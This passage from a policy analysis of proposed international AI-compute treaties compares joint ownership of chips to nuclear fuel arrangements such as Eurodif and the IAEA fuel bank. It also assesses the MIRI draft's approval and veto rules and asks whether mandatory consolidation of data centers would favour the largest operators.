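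Eurodif built a single plant in France, which began production in 1979. Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran helped pay for it and were entitled to part of the output, but France kept the technology to itself. The IAEA's experts saw this as the better model for preventing the spread of weapons. But when the plant needed new technology, which happened once in about three decades, the partners had to rely on France's confidential assessment. A joint data center would have to choose new chips every few years, so its partners would face this problem much more often.

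Fixed shares also caused trouble. Italy had taken a 23 percent share of the output and had to pay for it even after it built fewer reactors than planned. A partner in a data center could more easily sell its spare computing time, if the other partners accepted the buyer.

### Iran's share of Eurodif

Iran joined Eurodif under the shah and lent about $1 billion for the plant. After the 1979 revolution, the new government canceled most of the country's nuclear program and stopped its payments to Eurodif. It later asked for the enriched uranium that went with its share, and France refused. The two governments settled the financial dispute in 1991, but Iran never received any fuel from the plant.

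The IAEA's experts mention Iran alongside Italy as a partner that could not use its share, and note that Iran got back most of its investment. Iranian officials have cited the case as proof that they cannot depend on foreign enrichment. Neither account mentions both that Iran had itself withdrawn from much of the deal and that, when it wanted the fuel again, its shares did not help it get any.

The same disagreement came up in 2025, when American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional consortium to enrich uranium for Iran and its Arab neighbors. The United States wanted enrichment in Iran to end, while Iran was open to a consortium if the enrichment took place on its own soil. Iran could have seized a plant there from its partners, but a plant elsewhere would have put Iran back in the position it had been in with Eurodif. Israel attacked Iran in June, before the negotiators had settled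 the question.

### Angarsk and the fuel bank

Russia and Kazakhstan founded the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, in 2007. Ukraine and Armenia joined later, each with a 10 percent share. The other shareholders can buy enriched uranium from Russia but have no access to the enrichment technology. Russia also keeps a reserve of 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there. The IAEA can ask Russia to release uranium from the reserve to a country whose supply has failed.

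Ukraine owned part of the Angarsk facility in Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again, on a much larger scale, in 2022. Its shares gave it no protection, but it could keep its reactors running because it had fuel in stock and could buy more from the American company Westinghouse.

The IAEA's own fuel bank avoids dependence on a country that enriches uranium. It opened in 2017 at a metals plant in eastern Kazakhstan and received its uranium in 2019. The bank holds 90 tonnes, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. Donors gave $150 million to buy the fuel and cover the first 20 years of costs. They included the United States, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit whose share came from the investor Warren Buffett.

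A country can buy from the bank at the market price if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. It must also have a full safeguards agreement. The IAEA must have found no diversion of the country's declared material, and there must be no open safeguards case against the country before the IAEA's board.

The IAEA's experts had thought countries would probably have to give up enrichment in return for such a guarantee. The bank does not require this. That avoided the kind of dispute that had defeated earlier plans, but it also made the bank less useful for stopping the spread of enrichment.

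No country drew on the bank in its first five years. That might mean the bank discourages suppliers from cutting customers off, or that the market works well enough without it.

### Computation is easier to share and easier to withhold

A reactor operator must have the fuel on site, and that fuel could be enriched further for weapons. Enriching uranium to 3.5 percent, a usual level for power reactors, takes about six-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Sharing chips carries less of this risk, because customers can use them over a network from another country without ever possessing them. The facility's operator can also cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but it cannot take back trained models that the customer has already downloaded.

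Computation is a less reliable supply than nuclear fuel because a supplier can halt a customer's work at once. Power reactors typically refuel every one to two years, so a country that lost its supplier just after refueling would have many months to find another. Computing time cannot be stored, so a country's hospitals and banks would notice within seconds if a data center cut them off.

Chips also make a poor reserve. The fuel bank's uranium keeps for a very long time. The bank's $150 million would buy about 4,800 H100s at mid-2025 prices, with nothing left for a building or electricity, and the chips might last five years instead of 20. Their share of the world's capacity would also shrink. If that capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a reserve that held 1 percent of it today would hold about 0.09 percent in two years.

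A reserve of computing power would not have to sit idle, however. Its operator could rent out the chips for work that can wait, such as scientific simulations, and interrupt that work when a member lost its normal supply. The rent would help pay for replacement chips. But 4,800 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in about two and a half days, so the reserve would itself need inspectors.

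### Proposals for pooled chips and joint projects

Europe already shares computers much as Eurodif shared enriched uranium. LUMI, a supercomputer that opened in Finland in 2022, belongs to EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating governments. EuroHPC allocates half of the computing time, and the countries that helped pay for the machine divide the rest according to their contributions. Within three years of the opening, EuroHPC had chosen to fund a successor designed for AI.

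In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for AI data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. She compared the plan to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries run together. The data centers are meant to give European researchers and companies more computing power, and the plan does not restrict what anyone else may build.

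Belfield's allied project, which would gather the largest training runs in secure facilities, is closer to consolidation. The United States, its allies and AI companies would begin with a pilot, invest more if it worked, and then bring in the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield thinks such a project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one led by a large technology company or a single government.

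Cost is part of his argument. Writing in 2024, he thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, about 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Countries jointly paid for Eurodif's uranium plant, which had an electricity demand not far below that of the training run. A slightly smaller plant needs about 3 gigawatts at full output. The cost gives most governments a good reason to pool their money, but a company that can afford its own data centers would need another reason to join, such as access to chips it could not otherwise buy.

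Belfield's project would also try to build the models that MIRI wants to prevent. Its run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 200,000 times the limit in MIRI's draft. China might see an allied project of that size as a reason to speed up its own work. Under a halt, by contrast, a joint facility would mostly run existing models.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, is much closer to the 1946 plan. It proposes that a single international institution develop the most advanced AI and that everyone else stop. Like the plan for the Atomic Development Authority, the proposal would make any rival project illegal regardless of its purpose. The United States and China would have to hand their most advanced work to an institution that neither controlled.

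Harack and colleagues judge that countries could today check whether an international project misuses what its members contribute, because joint institutions normally give their members enough information to do so. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries founded in the 1950s, as a case of governments pooling resources important to their security.

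That precedent supports shared rules better than shared ownership, because most mines and steelworks kept their owners while a common authority supervised the market. A joint project also reveals little about what its members do elsewhere. A government could contribute 50,000 chips and secretly train a model on other chips, the parallel program that worried the nuclear experts. Members would still need the inspections and searches that consolidation requires.

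The main supporters of these ideas are researchers and, for a purely European pool, EU officials. Neither the United States nor China has offered to share its most advanced chips with the other.

### Can members trust the supply?

The IAEA's experts listed what a country would want before relying on a joint supplier, including several sources, spare capacity for emergencies, a fair price, quick and impartial decisions, and a neutral way to determine whether a customer had kept its promises.

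Computing could meet the condition on spare capacity better than fuel does. If five equal data centers each kept 20 percent of their chips free, or used them only for work that could wait, any four could take over the fifth's work if it cut off its customers. The switch might take minutes if the customers' data and models were already at the other sites. But this would not help if one government could stop all five, for example through a licensing key or its control of replacement chips.

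Impartial decisions are harder to arrange. The experts pointed out that an IAEA guarantee would need the approval of the agency's board, so a customer would have to deal with 35 governments instead of one or a few. A hospital that has lost its computing power cannot wait for the board to meet, as a utility with months of fuel left can. Customers would be safest if the supply kept running until the board voted, but that rule would also give a member caught in a forbidden training run time to finish it.

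The parties could set different rules for training models and for running existing ones. An operator might be allowed to stop a suspicious training run at once but have to keep existing models running for hospitals, banks and public services until an impartial body had decided whether to stop them. That would resemble a fuel guarantee for the uses people depend on most. It would work only if operators could tell the two kinds of work apart and the parties had agreed who approves each.

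### Would joint ownership stop a seizure?

Joint ownership would not stop the host country's soldiers from seizing the facility. Foreign staff might notice preparations for a seizure, and the host would lose their skills if they left. The IAEA's experts thought that the oversight and division of expertise at Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, could make it extremely difficult for one country to break out alone. No member has tried, but Britain, Germany and the Netherlands are close allies, so their record is weak evidence of how the United States and China would behave.

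As a remedy, Barnard and colleagues proposed giving each major power a comparable stock of chips on its own territory. If the United States and China each hosted 100,000 jointly owned H100s and one seized the chips it hosted, the other could do the same and start a similar training run. The first to move would lead by a few days or weeks, depending on how quickly the other reacted.

Balanced stocks of chips might deter a government that wanted an advantage over its rival, because the rival could respond with its own training run. They would be a poor safeguard if the danger were that nobody could control the resulting model, since a second run would add to that danger. A treaty meant to prevent superintelligence would therefore need some way to stop the first run.

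### Would staff take know-how home?

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for a Dutch engineering firm under contract to Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974, he helped translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and information about suppliers, and went on to lead much of the country's enrichment program. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Through it, Iran, which never got its fuel from Eurodif, acquired machines based on Urenco's designs.

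Britain, Germany and the Netherlands had believed that Urenco's international management and political oversight would keep its technology from spreading. Khan worked for a contractor, not for Urenco. A joint AI project would have to vet its contractors as carefully as its own staff, including the technicians who repair servers and the companies that write its software.

AI know-how could also spread faster than centrifuge know-how. Khan needed years to build factories and assemble working machines in Pakistan. An engineer who remembered a better training method could use it in their home country within days, if that country had enough chips. Inspectors would have no unusual equipment purchases to look for.

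How much staff could learn depends on what the members do together. People who maintain the power, cooling and servers for remote customers do not need to see the customers' code, but researchers who train a frontier model together must share much of what they know. The IAEA's experts made a similar distinction, recommending Urenco's model for partners that already had their own know-how and Eurodif's when most partners did not.

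A country with few chips could more easily join a Eurodif-style data center because the owners would risk fewer secrets by admitting it. The country would get computing time but learn little about building or running such a site. If the host cut it off, it would be no better prepared to manage alone than Iran was after Eurodif.

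## Who would decide which computations are allowed?

Somebody has to decide what people may run on the chips, regardless of who owns them. The MIRI draft has the most detailed rules on this. A company could keep running existing models for its customers without permission, as long as inspectors could verify that it was doing nothing else. It would need permission to train a new model above a certain size, and in practice the American and Chinese governments would decide whether to grant it.

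### A council of two

Under Article III, the Coalition Technical Body answers to the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The technical body keeps the list of approved training methods, reviews requests and proposes changes to the rules. The council appoints the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term, can recall them, and sets and funds the body's budget.

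The council can act only if both the United States and China agree, and either can veto a decision by the technical body. Challenge inspections of suspicious sites need the council's approval, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes against it within 12 hours.

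If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can act alone and immediately change the limits on training runs, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after 30 days unless both council members approve it. A government that disliked a new limit could let it lapse by withholding approval, although nothing in Article III stops the Director-General from issuing the same change again the next day.

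### Three requests

If a Brazilian company has 1,000 H100s in a declared facility and wants to train a new model, what it has to do depends on the size of the training run.

| Size of the run | Time on 1,000 H100s | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.4 hours | No approval |
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.5 days | Disclosure of code and data; written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector |
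| 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 23 days | An exemption from a ban |

For the smallest run, the company does not have to file a report. It can use training methods that are not on the approved list, although the separate ban on some AI research still applies. Negotiators would need to add a rule that successive runs on one model count together. Otherwise the company could reach 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 60 small runs.

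Before a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, Brazil's government must report it to the technical body and provide all the code and data and an estimate of the computation. The technical body's staff examine the data under supervision and can refuse the run if they don't get enough access. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check that the code uses only approved methods. Both countries' inspectors must consent in writing, and either can demand changes. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. The draft allows such runs only for new models, because it bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP.

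A run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP is twice the general limit, so the company needs an exemption. The candidates named in the draft are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and the Director-General can add other activities that he or she considers safe. Either council member can veto the exemption. Read literally, Article IV would also require both inspectors to consent to the exempted run, since it applies to everything above 10^22 FLOP.

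### Refusing for the wrong reasons

An inspector could withhold consent without giving a reason and would have no deadline for answering. Delay could hurt the company almost as much as a refusal. A run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP would cost roughly $300,000, based on MIRI's estimate of $1 million for 10^24 FLOP. If the company kept its 1,000 chips idle for the run, they would lose about $17,000 in value a day, so after 18 days the company would have lost as much as the training would cost.

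The inspector's government might want the delay for commercial reasons, because the Brazilian company could be competing with American and Chinese ones. That government could also learn from the request, because Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The draft forbids inspectors to take data off site, and other governments would not get the finished model unless its owner agreed. But an engineer who has read a competitor's code could still remember ideas from it. The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website is stricter about sharing, since its agency would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation.

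A government could also hold up approvals to win a trade dispute or punish a country for its vote at the United Nations. The United States already uses access to chips in its foreign policy, for example with the United Arab Emirates. Exemptions would be especially useful this way because the draft sets no test for what is safe.

The company could not appeal. Brazil's government could raise a concern under Article XI, and the government that had refused consent would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If Brazil found the explanation unsatisfactory, it could ask the Executive Council to settle the matter, but the refusing government would have a veto there. The draft provides no court or independent panel.

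### How scientists share computers

Scientists already have to apply to committees for time on large shared computers. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) describes the procedure for Europe's jointly funded machines. Technical staff and outside experts review each proposal for excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. Successful applicants get access within a month of the closing date and keep it for six months. The call had six closing dates in 2026, so a scientist who missed one or was turned down could try again about two months later.

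Larger requests get more scrutiny, as they would under the MIRI draft. EXCELLERAT, a European supercomputing project for engineers, lists a "Fast Lane" for companies that need up to 50,000 GPU hours and a separate process for those that need more. On chips as fast as H100s, 50,000 hours would be about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is in the range where the MIRI draft requires two inspectors to consent.

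Politics affects who can apply. Scientific users must be established in an EU member state or an associated country, according to EuroHPC JU. Among companies, winners of certain EU innovation awards skip further evaluation and get priority, according to slides from the ADR Association (2025), a European group for AI, data and robotics. But these preferences are public, so applicants know about them in advance.

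CERN has a similar arrangement for the computers that analyze its collisions. Each large experiment estimates how much computing it will need, independent reviewers examine the estimate, and participating countries pledge capacity. The reviewers can cut a request they think is too high, but they have no reason to fear that the result of the computation will be dangerous.

Reviewers at EuroHPC and CERN turn people down mainly because computing time is scarce. A rejected scientist can also look elsewhere, since EuroHPC allots only 35 to 50 percent of each machine's capacity, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. Under the MIRI draft, the Brazilian company could not take a refused run to another data center, because the run would be illegal in every member country. A treaty would therefore need better procedures than EuroHPC's, but the procedures in the draft are weaker.

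### Listing what is forbidden or what is allowed

A rule can forbid specific methods or allow only those on a whitelist. The MIRI draft does both. It forbids certain kinds of research without oversight, such as work that would greatly reduce the computation needed to train a powerful model. For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, it allows only whitelisted methods.

With a list of forbidden methods, a researcher who invented a dangerous training method could use it until the technical body recognized the danger and added it to the list. A whitelist would forbid the new method until the body approved it. It would also make inspection easier, because inspectors would only have to compare the code with a list. Scher and colleagues add that an unfamiliar method in a company's code would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

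A whitelist would make even harmless new methods illegal until someone approved them, including methods for making models safer or for training them on less personal data. Either council member could veto an addition, for instance because a rival's company had invented it. The whitelist would also become outdated if the technical body was slow or cautious. Officials would have a reason to be cautious, because approving a dangerous method could cause a disaster, while few people would hear about a useful method they rejected.

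The choice between a list of forbidden methods and a whitelist could depend on the size of the run, as it partly does in the draft. Mistakes are less dangerous in small runs, so a list of forbidden methods may be enough for them. Larger runs could use the whitelist, with a quick trial procedure for new methods. For example, a company might test a new method at 10^21 FLOP and submit the results with its request for a larger run.

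### Vetoes and majorities

No member of the IAEA's board has a veto. Under the IAEA's statute, the board includes the countries most advanced in nuclear technology and 22 others that the full membership elects by region. Each country has one vote. A simple majority of those voting decides most questions, but the budget requires a two-thirds majority.

A vote in November 2024 shows how this works when a country lobbies board members. Britain, France and Germany wanted a resolution against Iran. Iran International reported that Iran's foreign minister telephoned his counterparts in six countries on the board, including Brazil and South Africa, to ask them to oppose it. The resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and either could have blocked it if board members had a veto.

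The website's alternative draft is closer to this model. Its 15-member council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority could change a training limit, and because ten members make a quorum, six votes might be enough. An exemption for a large training run would need two-thirds of the council, or ten votes.

If each of *n* governments has a veto and independently approves a request with probability *p*, the request passes with probability *p*^*n*. Suppose each government approves 90 percent of harmless requests and 30 percent of dangerous ones.

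| Rule | Harmless requests approved | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Two governments, each with a veto | 81% | 9% |
| Five governments, each with a veto | 59% | 0.2% |
| Majority of 15 governments | over 99.9% | 5% |

On these assumptions, a majority vote of 15 members makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than two governments with vetoes. But governments do not judge independently. If eight of the 15 members followed the same powerful ally, that ally could get its own dangerous project approved and its rivals' harmless ones refused. Vetoes would let the rivals block the dangerous project, but they would also let any one member stop useful work for everybody.

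A council member could also use its veto to hide cheating, by blocking an inspection on its own territory. The parties could therefore use different rules for different decisions. Raising the limit on training runs might require unanimity, since a mistake could be irreversible. Inspections could go ahead unless a large majority objected, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A majority might be enough to approve routine training requests, if the limits on size already kept the danger low.

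### Who could switch the chips off?

If the technical body could not verify how chips were being used, it could order their owner to power them off. Article VII also mentions remote controls that would let the Executive Council disable chips itself. The council could use these controls in Brazil whenever the United States and China agreed, and Brazil would have no vote. But the United States could block a shutdown in Texas by vetoing the technical body's order and withholding its agreement from the council. The power to switch chips off would therefore be weakest against the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI.

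Scher and colleagues mention another option that would not depend on the council. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's clusters. This would remove the veto, but an official in one country could then destroy billions of dollars' worth of the other's computing power because of a false alarm or an unrelated quarrel.

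A temporary pause would be less dangerous. For example, either government might be allowed to stop a training run for 72 hours, but need the other's agreement or a vote by a wider group to stop it for longer. The Brazilian company's 23-day run could survive a three-day interruption. Repeated pauses would amount to a ban, so the treaty would have to limit how often a government could order them, as the MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country.

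### Two powers and everyone else

Scher and colleagues defend the small council mainly on practical grounds. No agreement would work without the United States and China, and neither would accept limits that the other could escape. A small council can also change the rules faster. It could later admit countries with significant power or influence over AI development, though Scher and colleagues leave that choice to negotiators.

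The rivalry between the United States and China also offers some protection, since neither could turn the technical body against the other. But it doesn't protect other countries when the two agree. The council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, and members would need its consensus to sell each other chipmaking machines. The two countries could use these powers to preserve their lead over everyone else while presenting this as a safety measure.

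Other governments would have little say. The council could invite some of them to its discussions, but they would have no vote. It could amend the agreement by itself, and its amendments would bind every member. All members could attend a review conference every three years and recommend changes, but the council could ignore them. A country that left would lose its covered clusters, and countries that never joined would be cut off from new chips.

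India has refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty since the 1960s, arguing that it discriminates against countries without nuclear weapons, and has built its own weapons. It could make a similar complaint about a chip treaty. India might join anyway to avoid losing access to chips, but a government that joins under pressure has less reason to help find hidden clusters.

A wider council would also bring difficulties. A history of disputes over seats on the IAEA's board, compiled by the Vienna research center VCDNP (2026), has the heading "Consultations Without End" for the years 1979 to 1981. IAEA members adopted an amendment to enlarge the board in 1999, but amendments take effect only after two-thirds of members accept them. This one had still not taken effect when the IAEA's legal office published an appeal from Rafael Grossi, who became director general in 2019, for governments to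 accept it. Governments could not wait that long to set AI policy. As a compromise, the United States and China could keep their vetoes over the main limits while a larger group decided on exemptions and complaints.

### Making refusals fairer

A treaty could require whoever made the decisions to give reasons. A full explanation might reveal a company's secrets, so inspectors could choose a reason from a published list, such as "insufficient access to data" or "method not approved". The technical body could also publish how often each country's inspectors refused applicants from every other country. An analyst would need about 60 requests from each group of applicants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 90 and 70 percent. A small country might take years to make that many requests, but bias against a large one should show up sooner.

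In the website's draft, a request counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, so inspectors could not refuse one by ignoring it. But the agency can extend the period as often as it likes, and a government's only remedy is to complain about excessive delay to the agency's director or the council. Limiting the agency to one extension would give applicants more protection.

Automatic approval is also risky. If the agency could review 100 requests a month and governments submitted 150, it would have to approve 50 without reading them. A government with a dangerous run to hide might submit many harmless requests to make it more likely that the dangerous one is approved unread. Automatic approval would be safer for runs just above 10^22 FLOP than for those near the limit. If the agency missed the deadline for a larger run, the request could go to an appeals panel instead.

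The panel would need technically qualified members from countries other than the one that had refused. The United States and China would probably not let it overrule them on security, but they might accept a panel that could order a new review by different inspectors or rule that a stated reason was not on the list. The panel's staff could follow the rule in the IAEA's statute that employees take no instructions from governments, whereas the inspectors in the MIRI draft openly represent their own governments.

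Sunset clauses, which make a rule expire unless someone renews it, work well for refusals and emergency measures. For example, a refusal might expire after six months so that the company could apply again under the current whitelist. Sunset clauses work much less well for the main limits if both council members must agree to renew them. Either government could then end the limit of 10^24 FLOP by declining to renew it, and start a larger run the next day without breaking the agreement.

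## Would mandatory consolidation favour the largest data-center operators?

Rules about who may compute also affect who can make money from computing. A few companies already own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad.

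That leaves about 24 percent for everyone else. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this group but thinks its most important members are "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave, the largest of dozens of neoclouds, has 850 megawatts of data center capacity. These figures show roughly who controls the chips, not who legally owns them, since outside investors own part of some data centers.

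Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Google's quarter contributes 625, and the other four companies' combined 46 percent adds at least 529, the figure for an equal split, so AI chips score at least about 1,150. Under American antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counted as highly concentrated.

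Ordinary cloud computing is concentrated too. The *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), concludes that Microsoft and Amazon each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area. Less than 1 percent of customers switch provider each year, partly because providers charge them to move their data out. The CMA also found that renting out AI chips was still a separate business with few customers, mostly model developers, so its figures are weak evidence about competition in AI hosting. They are more useful as a warning that customers seldom switch once they have chosen a provider.

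### How a mandate could help large operators

Suppose inspecting a declared site costs $5 million a year regardless of its size, about the annual fee that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges each operating power reactor. A chip that costs $31,000 and lasts five years costs its owner $6,200 a year. A large site would divide the inspection cost among so many chips that it would add little to that figure, but the same cost could put a small site out of business.

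| Chips at the site | Inspection cost per chip per year | Compared with the yearly cost of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $50 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | $500 | 8% |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | 81% |
| 40 | $125,000 | 20 times as much |

Inspection costs would depend partly on the size of the facility, because 100,000 chips take longer to count than 1,000. But vetting the staff and securing the building could cost nearly as much at a small site as at a large one.

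Under the MIRI draft, owners of small clusters would mostly avoid this expense by moving into a larger site. If the operator of a site with 100,000 chips divided the cost equally among them, a university with 40 H100s would pay only an extra $2,000 a year. But the operator would have little reason to charge so little, because the university would have to move by a legal deadline and could not threaten to keep its machines where they were. If only one suitable site had space, its operator could raise the price almost to the point where the university would sell its chips instead.

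Leaving would also be difficult. Cloud customers rarely switch even though they only have to move data and software. The university would have to move its machines, give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval.

Waiting for approval would also hurt small companies more than large ones, which can shift work to other chips. If a start-up's first 1,000 chips arrived two weeks before their approval, the delay would waste about $240,000 of the chips' working life. Approval rules can also favor particular companies. The American licensing rule for Malaysia, for example, exempts buyers with an American parent company. ChinaTalk notes that license processing times have risen steeply in the last few years, so an American cloud company in Johor may well get its chips long before a Malaysian competitor does.

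A limit on the number of sites would be even more valuable to the companies that already had sites, because a newcomer would have to buy or rent space from one of them. Large operators could also send more engineers to the committees that write security standards. They might support a rule requiring armed guards at every site day and night, which would cost them very little per chip. It would be hard to prove a commercial motive, since the guards might be necessary.

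### Why the effect might be small

Mandatory consolidation would not directly increase the share of chips that the largest companies own. If small clusters made up 3 percent of the world's chips and all moved into those companies' buildings, the companies would house more chips but not own more. Large sites could stay where they are, so a neocloud with 10,000 chips in one secure building would not have to rent space from another company.

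Remote use is also normal, even for the most advanced developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and both own very little of that hardware. They compete with Google and Microsoft while renting chips from one or both of them. Many universities and start-ups rent too, but OpenAI and Anthropic spend enough to make suppliers compete for their business, and a university with 40 chips does not.

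A halt to frontier training could even weaken the large operators. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training, and the MIRI draft would forbid much of that work. If cloud companies lost those customers, they would have many idle chips to rent out. Rental prices might fall so far that small owners would be better off selling their machines and renting from the cloud.

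### Did small operators leave under other mandates?

Financial regulators imposed a similar mandate after the 2008 financial crisis, requiring traders to put many standard derivatives through a clearing house, a company that stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the contract. Most smaller traders use the clearing house through a broker, much as the university would deal with the inspectorate through its host.

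The number of American brokers licensed for this work fell from 190 in March 2005 to 63 in December 2023, according to the Chicago Fed's *How Concentrated Is the Clearing Ecosystem* (2024). The CFTC Market Risk Advisory Committee (2024), which advises the American derivatives regulator, found that many of the firms that left were not affiliated with a bank. The ten largest brokers now hold more than 80 percent of customers' money. The committee says the business has increasingly high fixed costs and few new entrants.

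The mandate is only part of the explanation, because the decline began five years before Congress passed it in 2010. Banks also faced stricter capital rules, and an article on Euro2day attributes the decline to low interest rates, which reduced what brokers could earn on customers' deposits. The number of firms that clear swaps, the contracts most affected by the mandate, fell less sharply, from 23 in 2014 to 17 in 2023. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for customers' money rose from 622 in 2007 to 891 in 2023, which is below the minimum for AI chips.

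Clearing houses are more concentrated than brokers. LCH, based in London, still dominates the clearing of dollar interest rate swaps for brokers' clients, although a Chicago competitor, CME, entered the market after the crisis. Patel (2026), in *Central Clearing Mandates and Market Power*, explains that a clearing house with more contracts can offset more of them against each other, so its members need less collateral. This attracts more contracts. Data centers cannot offset one customer's chips against another's, so hosting should be less prone to monopoly than clearing.

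But competition also led both clearing houses to relax their collateral calculations, though they stayed above the regulator's minimum. Hosts competing for small clusters might similarly spend less on security, so a treaty would need to set a minimum security standard.

The clearest evidence that small customers leave comes from credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. In 2016, new rules made it more expensive to trade them without a clearing house. *Client Clearing and Market Structure in CDS Markets* (Gadgil, 2026) reports that many smaller clients then stopped trading swaps on individual borrowers rather than pay the fixed costs of clearing. Clients that did begin clearing traded with more dealers than before, which increased competition, but no new dealers entered the market.

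Security rules for dangerous pathogens had a different result. A 2002 law requires American laboratories that work with anthrax, Ebola and certain other pathogens to register with the government, vet their staff and accept inspections. A 2010 study by Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the law. It found that, contrary to expectations, research had not become centralized in a few institutions. But scientists entered and left the field more often, and each paper cost two to five times as much in research funding. The government had also greatly increased its spending on such research after the anthrax letters of 2001, and this support, which the derivatives brokers lacked, may have kept small laboratories in the field.

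### Protecting small owners

A treaty could oblige large operators to house other people's chips on equal terms. The United States has imposed a similar duty on local telephone companies. In 1992, the Federal Communications Commission ordered them to let competitors install equipment in their exchanges. A federal appeals court overturned the order in 1994 because Congress had not clearly authorized it. Congress then wrote the duty into the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and required the terms to be "just, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory".

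Rules requiring a host to treat tenants' chips and its own equally would have to cover repair times, network speed, access for the tenant's technicians and help with moving out, as well as rent. A host that repaired its own servers within an hour and a tenant's within a week could drive the tenant away without raising the rent.

The European Union may soon place related duties on the two largest clouds. In June 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). At the end of November, it expected to decide within weeks. The act limits how far gatekeepers may favor their own services and requires them to let customers take their data elsewhere, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft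 cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. These duties would not oblige Amazon to house a customer's own chips. Britain has been more cautious. In March 2026, the CMA accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on data-transfer fees and on making their services work with others, according to Tech Policy Press. Non-binding commitments would give little protection to chip owners legally required to move their chips into an operator's facility.

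Governments could regulate the rent as well. Forty H100s draw about 28 kilowatts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data center needs roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $39,000 a year. A regulator could cap the rent at that figure plus the cost of space, staff and security and a reasonable profit. If the cap were too low, operators would have no reason to build spare capacity, and small owners might have nowhere to put their chips by the deadline.

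Inspection costs are easier to share. Governments could pay them from taxes or charge the same fee for every chip. Suppose a country had 100 sites with 100,000 chips each and 1,000 sites with 1,000 chips each. If inspections cost $5 million a year per site, the total would be $5.5 billion a year, or $500 for each of the 11 million chips. Under a per-chip fee, large sites would pay ten times the cost of their own inspections, and small sites would pay a tenth of theirs. Large operators would object that the small sites caused 91 percent of the cost while holding 9 percent of the chips. An inspectorate short of money might agree and try to close the small sites.

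Small sites might survive if their inspections cost less. A hundred H100s would need almost four months to complete a forbidden training run, so inspectors could visit such a site every three months and rely on sealed recording equipment in between. If each visit cost $20,000, inspections would cost $800 per chip per year. Several universities could share a site and split the bill. But keeping small sites open would give the inspectorate many more buildings to watch, which consolidation is supposed to avoid.

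Tenants may also worry that a host that develops its own AI could learn from their work or serve them last. Gadgil found a similar conflict in financial clearing, where dealers had more pricing power over clients whose trades they also cleared. Forbidding all hosts from developing AI would force Google and Microsoft to break up their businesses. A narrower rule could send small clusters to companies that mainly rent out space, such as Equinix and Digital Realty, which already house customers' own machines.

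Small owners would also be safer with a second host ready to take them. In March 2021, the bank Credit Suisse lost $4.7 billion when the investment firm Archegos collapsed. The losses had nothing to do with the bank's clearing business, but clients that relied heavily on it for clearing then reduced their cleared positions, especially if they had few other clearing agents.

### What the US government would owe owners

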